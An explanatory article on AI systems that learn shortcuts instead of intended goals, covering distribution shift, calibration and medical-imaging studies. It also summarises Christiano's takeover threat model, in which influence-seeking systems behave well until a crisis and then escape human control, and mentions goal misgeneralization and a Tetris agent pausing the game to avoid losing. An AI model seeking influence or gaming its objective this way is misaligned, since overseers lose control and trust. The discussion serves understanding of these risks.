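# Failures of AI systems that match patterns without grasping intent, in safety-critical use

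## What it means to match a pattern and miss its purpose

Most AI systems learn their task from examples rather than written rules. A developer supplies thousands or millions of past cases, usually with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs agree with those answers. The procedure favours any regularity in the data that improves this agreement, including regularities with no lasting connection to the system's purpose. While such a regularity holds, the results look the same whether the system relies on it or on something relevant to that purpose. When the regularity stops holding, the system still relies on it, and the resulting errors can hurt people in a hospital or on a road.

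Suppose a bus company wants its vehicles to brake whenever a child near a stop may step into the road. It trains a braking model on a year of recorded drives and scores the model by how often its braking matches the drivers'. Local schools hand out yellow vests, so almost every child in the recordings wears one, and the model learns to brake for the vests. It does well on other recordings from the same year and in its first months on the road. Then the schools stop handing out vests, and the buses no longer brake for some of the children.

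The *intended goal* is what the people deploying a system want it to achieve, which here is that no bus hits a child. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. The company's proxy is agreement with past drivers. A *shortcut* is a cue, like the vest, that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not reliably linked to the intended goal. People choose the proxy, and a model can satisfy it perfectly without achieving the goal. If the recorded drivers habitually braked late, for example, a perfect imitator would too. The shortcut, which nobody chose, is in the training data, and a better proxy would not have removed it.

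*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use; *drift* is distribution shift that develops over time at one place of use. The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the vests disappear. In label shift, the share of positive cases changes, as when far fewer scenes contain a child during the school holidays. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes, perhaps because a new law requires buses to stop for any child on the kerb. Harm can also occur without any shift. The few children without vests were in danger from the first day, and a good average score would have hidden that danger.

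### Pulling cue and goal apart

Testers can find out what a model responds to by changing the cue while holding the goal fixed, or changing the goal while holding the cue fixed. For the bus, they could place a child at the kerb without a vest, then hang a vest on a fence with no child in sight. If the bus brakes for the fence but not for the child, its output depends on the vest, and "not grasping intent" doesn't have to mean anything more than this dependence.

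Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it. At least three rules would have solved the original task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the original layout cannot show which rule the network learned. The example has limits, because convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, cannot use the position shortcut.

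An image classifier that relies on the background can miss an animal that is there or report one that isn't. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that failed to recognise cows on a beach, where the usual grass was missing, and one that labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". They also pass on an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, which rats can barely see. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze this way once the experimenters controlled for smell.

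Someone has to state the goal before the test can begin, because nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the correct rule. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A good result also shows only that the model doesn't rely on the cue being tested, and a bus that ignores vests may still brake for school bags. Sometimes the output follows neither the cue nor the goal. In heavy rain at night, the braking model may detect nothing because it lacks the ability, not because it learned the wrong rule.

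Research on *goal misgeneralization* depends on this last distinction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term for agents, trained by trial and error on rewards, that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. It compares the problem to unreliable cues in ordinary classifiers. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that a model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave consistently with some other goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart, since in real settings a wrong goal may reduce capability.

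Philosophers and researchers dispute whether any AI system understands anything, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same machine can qualify as understanding under accounts based on abilities but not under those that require an internal model of the world. The test of cue against goal does not depend on settling this dispute, because it concerns only outputs.

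### How fast performance falls, and whether anyone is told

Suppose the vests wear out one by one over a year. The braking model then suffers a *gradual failure*, a loss of performance that builds up over weeks or years with no single moment of breakdown. Its pace depends on how quickly the mix of cases changes. If every school withdraws its vests on the same Monday, the failure is abrupt. Both would be *silent failures*, meaning that they produce no error signal, because the bus's cameras would still work and its software would still run. Learned models are prone to silent failures. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) reports that existing methods have difficulty deciding whether a new input is similar enough to the training data for the model to be trusted.

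*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) documents a gradual, silent failure in one of the study's four hospital systems, which estimated which inpatients would need intensive care within a day. The system kept issuing scores while its predicted risks drifted steadily away from patients' actual outcomes, and its ranking of patients hardly changed during the first six months. The decline was associated mainly with missing and late inputs, which points to deteriorating data more than to a misread goal.

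*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports an abrupt, silent failure in breast screening. When a commercial AI reader was run on past mammograms, its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that was also abrupt but hard to miss. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the model was raising spurious alarms after the pandemic altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

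The example of a gradual change that somebody could see is less certain. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) compares actual with predicted hospital readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, month by month, for more than four years. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, then perhaps fell slowly in the last year. Even a visible trend needs interpreting, because fewer readmissions than predicted may mean a worse model or better care.

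Detecting a failure depends largely on things outside the model, such as monitoring. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tried Google's mammography system at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016. At the two screening services, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers. Because the researchers were monitoring recall rates, they noticed the problem within about two weeks and adjusted the threshold. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends deciding in advance what levels should trigger a warning or a stop. The choice of measure also matters. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that monitoring error rates will not trigger an alert when a provider changes its language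 model without notice.

Operators also cannot count on the person at the screen to notice a failure. *Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. Finlayson and colleagues cite a computer aid for mammography that radiologists relied on so heavily that they became worse at detecting disease themselves. A failure discovered late does not prove that the model has got worse. If children in one district never had vests, the braking model failed there from the start, even if an inquiry found the fault only three years later.

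### Safety-critical use

A use is *safety-critical* when failure can harm the system's users, the public or the environment. The National Academies' examples include flight controls, ventilators, car braking and diagnostic imaging. Engineers measure risk by combining how often a harm would occur with how severe it would be. They call a system safe when that risk, which is never zero, is below what society will tolerate.

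Learned models fit awkwardly into that practice. The committee considers a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas safety standards for software aim for failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. In traditional safety analysis, engineers also look for parts that break, and no part breaks in the bus example. A newer standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, addresses systems that work as designed but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

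On the road, it also matters whether the system or a person is supposed to be driving. An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, or levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must stay engaged.

### Reading the numbers

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the common measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The model was tested on data from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. This was an *external validation*, a test on data from places or times that the developers did not use. A cut-off of 10 percent estimated probability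 for "high risk" divided the women into four groups.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95 percent). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 296 of 460 (64 percent). *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 414 of 578 (72 percent).

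Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Nearly half of these women had a malignant tumour. If only one woman in a hundred had one, fewer than 3 percent of alerts would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. Davis and colleagues report a similar drop at Vanderbilt in February 2021, when staff began applying a suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients. The number of patients to screen for each true case rose from a median of 19 to 136, while it stayed at about 22 among the original group.

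All three percentages apply to a single cut-off. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, regardless of cut-off. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10 percent cut-off.

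*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent will turn out to have the condition. The *calibration slope* measures whether predictions are too extreme. The ideal slope is 1; below that, high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. In Kopanitsa's intensive-care example, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that, while AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. Because the slope applies to the logarithm of the odds, a slope of 0.71, taken alone, means that a predicted risk of 90 percent corresponds to a real risk of about 83 percent, and a predicted risk of 10 percent to about 17 percent.

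A model with a good calibration slope can still predict risks that are too high or too low overall. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, yet 23 percent more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. The journal version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), therefore recommends looking at a full calibration plot and a measure of whether the model improves decisions, as well as the AUROC.

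### Kinds of evidence

An experiment that separates the cue from the goal can show what a system's output depends on, but not how often the cue and the goal differ in practice. Audits of systems in use can measure how often the output is wrong for real patients or passengers, and repeated audits can measure how fast that changes, but they usually don't reveal why. Accident investigators can reconstruct a chain of causes in detail, but only for one event at a time. Incident registers can show that a type of failure occurs, but nobody can calculate its rate from them without also knowing how many uses went well.

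## Why learned cues part from goals, and why the loss can be slow

### What training by average error rewards

Training starts with a model whose outputs are close to random. For each of many thousands of batches of examples, the procedure measures the average error, calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would alter it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The calculation does not depend on why an input goes with the right answer. In the bus company's recordings, a weight that ties a patch of yellow to braking lowers the error in almost every scene with a child, so it grows quickly. Weights that respond to a child's body help less consistently at first, because bodies vary with posture, distance and light.

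Once a model predicts well from one cue, it has less pressure to learn others. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, each training example pushes on the model's output in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. A scene that the model already classifies correctly with 99 percent confidence pushes a fiftieth as hard as one where its confidence in the right answer is 50 percent. Geirhos and colleagues write that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the standard optimisation methods favour simple functions anyway. In one of their examples, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture had been enough to sort the training pictures and shape counted for little.

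A few exceptions in the training data may not correct this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a small image network to find breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. They chose the 800 training images so that 98 percent of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98 percent of the cancerous tissue came from the other. The network classified 99 percent of the validation images correctly, because these had the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it got 55.3 percent right overall and 9.2 percent in the worst combination. Yet it had correctly classified all 16 training images that were exceptions to the pattern, apparently by memorising them.

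Simple cues lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy in the worst group was 7.3 percent in a task about smiling faces where the misleading cue was the opacity of a watermark. It was 38.2 percent when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was a person's gender, which a network has to piece together from many features. The conditions were deliberately harsh, with little data and a nearly perfect false correlation, so these figures represent a severe case rather than a typical one.

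### Equal scores, different rules

Delzer and Bender made the shortcut hard to avoid. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied cases in which the data would also have supported a better rule. They call a training process *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns then depends on accidents such as the random numbers from which training starts.

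The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. But in the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 23 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 40 percent. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

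The same thing happened with medical models. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values of the last training stage. The copies' AUROC varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. Two copies that were almost equally well calibrated on every familiar camera had markedly different calibration on the new one.

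They also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 scored similarly on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. If the models had relied on physiology alone, their predictions should have barely changed, although kidney function does vary over the day. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. In two versions that differed only in their random starting values, the changes to the records altered many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

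Retraining with new random values can therefore help diagnose a defect. If every copy has it, the data probably cause it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged suspicious. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the test. If the defect varies from copy to copy, the data did not determine which rule the model learned, and a better rule need not reduce accuracy. For example, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test.

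### When a measure becomes a target

The score itself may be a poor stand-in for the goal, as when a health system uses the cost of care to measure the need for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose that each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow the same bell curve. When an option scores well above average, half of the excess is then true value, on average, and half is error. The highest-scoring of 100 options will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-scoring of a million about 4.9. The wider search finds a better option, but it also roughly doubles how much the score overstates that option's value. If some errors are enormous, a wider search mostly selects options with large errors, and the true value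 may hardly improve.

Systems that learn by trial and error search this way. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. The braking model, by contrast, stops searching when its training ends. After that, the gap between its proxy and its goal widens only if the world changes or somebody keeps optimising it, for example by retraining it every month to raise the same score.

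### The arithmetic of a gradual loss

Suppose a model relies on a cue in a share *w* of cases, the cue gives the right answer with frequency *q*, and the model's accuracy in all other cases is *a*. Its overall accuracy is

accuracy = *wq* + (1 − *w*)*a*.

Let *w* be 0.4 and *a* be 0.9. When *q* is 0.95, accuracy is 0.38 + 0.54 = 0.92. If *q* falls to 0.70, accuracy falls only to 0.28 + 0.54 = 0.82. Each one-point drop in *q* lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 of a point. If *q* fell by one point a month, it would take 25 months to reach 0.70. An auditor who checked 500 cases a month would see accuracy vary by about 1.2 points by chance, three times the monthly loss.

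How much accuracy a model can lose depends on *w*, which cannot be determined from test accuracy. A model with *w* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.8 also starts at 0.92.

| Frequency with which the cue is right (*q*) | Accuracy if *w* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9 | Accuracy if *w* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

This seems to be a practical worry, since versions of the kidney models with nearly equal scores relied on the time of day and the pattern of tests to different degrees. The formula is a simplification, because it holds *w* and *a* constant and assigns each case either to the cue or to everything else, while real models often blend several cues in one prediction.

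The average hides the harm to individuals. At launch, the cue leads the first model to give the wrong answer to 20 of every 1,000 people it assesses. By the time *q* has fallen to 0.70, that number has risen to 120. The number of people affected grows gradually, but the first 20 were harmed by plainly wrong answers on the first day, before any decline.

The people for whom a cue misleads may also have something in common. If one district's children never had vests, *q* is close to zero for them, whatever its average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a chest X-ray model that was right in 88.6 percent of cases overall but in only 41.7 percent for the group where it did worst.

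### Good ranking, wrong risks

A model's risk estimates can become less accurate without any change in AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a distortion that preserves this order leaves it unchanged, however far the scores end up from the true risks.

Suppose a change in a hospital's data doubles the odds that a model assigns to every patient. A predicted risk of 20 percent becomes 33 percent, and 50 percent becomes 67 percent. If the hospital sets its alert threshold at 30 percent, every patient who used to score between about 18 and 30 percent now triggers an alert.

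An unchanged model can also keep ranking patients equally well when the patient population changes. If a disease becomes rarer, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, the distribution of scores within each group stays the same and so does AUROC, but the predicted risks become too high. When the share of patients with the disease falls from 20 to 10 percent, a once-accurate predicted risk of 50 percent corresponds to a real risk of about 31 percent. A hospital that tracks only ranking would notice neither problem. Kopanitsa's intensive-care system behaved roughly like this in its first six months of use, when its calibration worsened much more than its ranking.

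### Predictions that change the data

The model itself can also change the world, because people act on its predictions and their actions shape the data that later models learn from. A hospital might give extra help to patients whose predicted risk of readmission is above 30 percent. Among 100 patients at 40 percent risk, the help works and only 20 return. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without noting who received help, the success of the first model makes the new one less accurate, because it learns that such patients have a 20 percent risk. They fall below the threshold, the help stops, and 40 of the next 100 return.

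Feedback can also strengthen a false cue. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from blood tests, and they order extra tests for patients they are worried about, so an extra test is a clue to risk. If a model's alerts prompt more tests, some of the extra tests will reflect its earlier alerts rather than a doctor's concern. More tests will also uncover more injuries among the flagged patients, while injuries in other patients may go unrecorded. The model would then look more accurate than it is.

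Geirhos and colleagues warn that repeated feedback may increase a model's reliance on the majority group. For example, people whom a service handles badly may stop using it, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model handles them worse. Each round changes the data only a little, so the loss builds up slowly. The average score may still look healthy because it no longer includes the people who left.

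### What makes a failure abrupt

In the formula, accuracy falls at *w* times the rate at which *q* falls. Failure is therefore sudden when something changes the cue for many cases at once.

Recoding an input can do this overnight. If a laboratory starts to report a blood value in different units and nobody updates the model, the model's input is immediately wrong for every patient. A new device can have a similar effect, as the software upgrade on the mammography equipment did. Accuracy can drop sharply, as it did on the two hospitals' tissue images. The network relied almost entirely on colour, so *w* was close to 1. When the share of images in which colour matched the diagnosis fell from 98 to 50 percent, accuracy fell from 99 to 55 percent.

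A threshold can turn a slow change into a sudden one. Suppose a bus brakes when its model's score for "child ahead" exceeds 0.50, and children at dusk usually score about 0.56. Dirt on the camera lowers that score by 0.01 a month. For five months the bus brakes as before. In the sixth and seventh months, it stops braking for most children at dusk, although the dirt is building up no faster than before. Someone watching the scores would have seen the decline months before the braking changed.

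### Cummings on reasoning under uncertainty

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that machine learning is unfit for changes that nobody foresaw, because it lacks top-down reasoning. People use this kind of reasoning all the time, drawing on experience and expectation to fill in what their senses miss. A driver on a snowy road, for example, sees fragments of a lane marking and infers the rest. In her account, machine learning does only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the sensors deliver. It detects patterns but has no sense of cause, which people need when they decide what to do in a new situation.

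Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying in a lane takes skill, stopping at a stop sign means following a rule, recognising the sign behind branches takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expertise. She accepts that learned systems perform well on skill tasks when their sensors are reliable, but expects them to fail as uncertainty grows. She doubts that engineers can solve this by collecting more examples, because every new sensor or condition would require more.

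Her example is a driverless shuttle that collided with a lorry. The lorry was backing up slowly, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this. The crash is weak evidence for her thesis because, by her own account, the shuttle could not drive in reverse, so it could not have backed away even if it had correctly inferred the lorry driver's intention.

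Her general claim is also out of date. Machine learning has since produced systems that work through unfamiliar problems in many steps, so the lack of top-down reasoning is not a fixed limit of the method. The claim still fairly describes many narrower models, such as one that converts a scan or a day's laboratory results directly into a score.

Another reply is that a system with a dependable cue may not need to understand anything. In the worked example, the cue was right 95 percent of the time and the rest of the model 90 percent, so removing the cue would probably have made the model worse. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues hold that whether the kidney models' reliance on the pattern of tests matters depends on how stable that pattern is in the hospital that uses them. Human reasoning is also not always the standard to copy, since, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim in medicine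 may be to do better than people.

The reply works only as long as somebody can guarantee that the cue is reliable. If the law required every child near a bus stop to wear a vest, the safety of a bus that braked for vests would depend on how well the authorities enforced the law rather than on the model. Cummings is concerned with situations where nobody can guarantee the cue, and there her argument keeps much of its force.

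### Christiano on goals that can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, applies the idea behind Goodhart's law to a whole society. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. But trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can achieve goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and goals they can't, such as less crime.

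Christiano expects proxies to diverge from goals over time. For example, police forces that optimise for fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security would at first reduce crime, but later suppress complaints and hide their failures. People would notice and improve the proxies, which would work for a while. Eventually the systems would become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, and there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

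The essay's other half describes a sudden failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well because performing well is a way to gain it. They would behave usefully until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, in which many automated systems failed at once and people could not regain control.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano called the account of the slow phase "misleading" in one respect, since the phase could seem quite short to an onlooker. Carl Shulman replied that half-failed states are unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, while people who could no longer do so would soon lose nearly all control.

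Christiano gives no measurements to support his argument, and it applies only partly to hospitals and roads because his mechanism needs continuing optimisation. A fixed sepsis or braking model is no longer being optimised, but it can still fail slowly as its cue becomes less reliable. The argument fits better where an organisation keeps retraining a system, or choosing among suppliers, using one convenient number. If the argument holds there, that number should keep improving after the outcome it stands for has stopped improving, which can be checked.

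### How far better training helps

Broader training can weaken shortcuts, which suggests they are not inevitable. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image network with a larger one first trained on 300 million images. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard network was right 26 percent of the time and the larger one 52 percent. But copies of the larger network still differed from one another about five times as much on these photographs as on the standard test. More data had improved the network's accuracy but had not determined which rule it would learn. Geirhos and colleagues also observe that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts.

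Developers can also correct for a known shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested five methods for doing this, and the best one on the tissue images raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2 to 68.7 percent. The same method slightly lowered average accuracy across the groups on a version of the data with a weaker false correlation. Four of the five methods also require someone to label which images contain the misleading cue. An automated tool for finding such cues could not produce usable labels for several of the datasets, and Delzer and Bender doubt that a user who didn't already know about the cue could have used the tool to get usable labels even for the others.

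Gourabathina and colleagues developed a correction that needs no such labels. It looks for patterns among the examples where the original model gave the right answer a low probability, and uses only those patterns to adjust the model. On bird photographs, it raised accuracy both overall and in the worst group. On the chest X-rays, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 41.7 to 75.3 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 88.6 to 79.6 percent, so a hospital that compared only overall accuracy would have kept the original model. The method cannot recover a feature that the original network never learned to represent, and it can help a neglected group only if the correction data include cases where the model failed on that group.

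## Experiments that expose shortcuts in medical image models

To expose a shortcut in a medical image model, researchers have to test the model on images where the cue no longer predicts the disease. They can use images from another hospital or edit existing ones. They can also train a model to predict something the images cannot show, such as a patient's diet, to find out what other information the images contain.

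### Testing at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. The team trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured each network's AUROC on new images.

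| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

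The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images, far better than on either hospital's images alone. It could have done this by recognising which hospital an image came from. More than 90 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80 percent of those without it came from NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is right most of the time. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the image's content, and it scored 0.861.

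Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

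The availability of this cue does not prove that the pneumonia networks used it. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both hospitals, AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, AUROC was 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

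This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue and that this inflated their scores on images from the hospitals they were trained on. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse elsewhere is weaker, because the confidence intervals of the two Indiana figures overlap and the network trained on all the images from both hospitals did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network.

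Some models work well at hospitals they weren't trained on. The network trained on equal rates performed almost as well in Indiana, and Zech and colleagues cite a system for detecting eye disease whose AUROC at other hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. But a model that does this may still rely on a shortcut. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that detects the tube would do well at any hospital with the same practice, yet it could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has no tube yet.

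### Editing the image

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also warn that external tests can miss a shortcut, because it may work just as well at the new hospital. They examined systems that other researchers had reported to be accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, performance fell on new datasets, and the team then looked for the cues responsible. They drew saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most affect a model's output, transformed images with a generative model, and edited images by hand. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, also lists the patient's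 position among the cues.

A saliency map shows where a cue is without identifying it. Erasing a text marker from an image by hand directly tests whether the model's diagnosis depends on that marker.

The way people assemble a dataset partly determines whether it contains such cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors for single image properties, including sharpness and contrast. These detectors could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation seems to have avoided these two shortcuts, though it may have left others.

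Newer tools generate the edits automatically. *RoentMod* (2026) describes one that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When its developers ran existing X-ray models on the edited images, adding one disease also raised the models' scores for others. This suggests that the models rely on which diseases tend to occur together. But the scores could also have risen because some lung diseases look alike, or because the tool changed more of the image than intended.

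A cue can also appear in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare three networks: the one under audit, one trained on data balanced for a suspect attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. They suspect a shortcut where the audited and attribute networks rely on the same regions and the balanced network does not account for the overlap. They then group images by the location of these regions. Error rates differed between groups, so an auditor can begin with the group that has the highest rate. The method worked on older and newer types of network, and on chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin images. The auditor must know in advance which attribute to suspect.

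### Predicting what the image cannot show

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. They used images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer* reports that there were more than 25,000 images. The predictions were better than chance, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as only moderate.

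Since beans leave no mark on a knee, the networks must have used something else that correlates with diet. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people near one clinic eat more refried beans, for example, a network that recognises the clinic can predict who eats them. The networks could also learn to tell the year an X-ray was taken. The team had little success removing such cues, because a network that lost one cue would, in Hill's words, "instead learn another it previously ignored".

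Some of the accuracy in predicting beer drinking may come from anatomy, because the size of a knee is a clue to a person's sex, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink. The experiment shows only that these images contain misleading cues. A network trained to grade arthritis might make little use of them, because the arthritis itself is visible.

Neural networks can predict race, sex and age from chest X-rays. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes a 2024 experiment by Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT that linked this ability to diagnostic errors. The group trained models on X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Most of the models had "fairness gaps", meaning their accuracy differed between men and women or between Black and white patients. The models best at predicting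 demographic traits had the largest gaps.

This pattern suggests that the models used demographic traits as shortcuts, but it is a correlation across models, and some other difference between them could explain both results. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes a general test based on the same idea. The test measures how strongly models encode a sensitive attribute and checks whether stronger encoding goes with larger fairness gaps.

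### Averages that hide a reversal

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide harmful shortcuts. On average, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, and many researchers have taken this to mean that such shortcuts are rare. The team trained 1,800 networks on four chest X-ray collections to separate images with any abnormal finding from those without one, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the networks, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the fifth collection.

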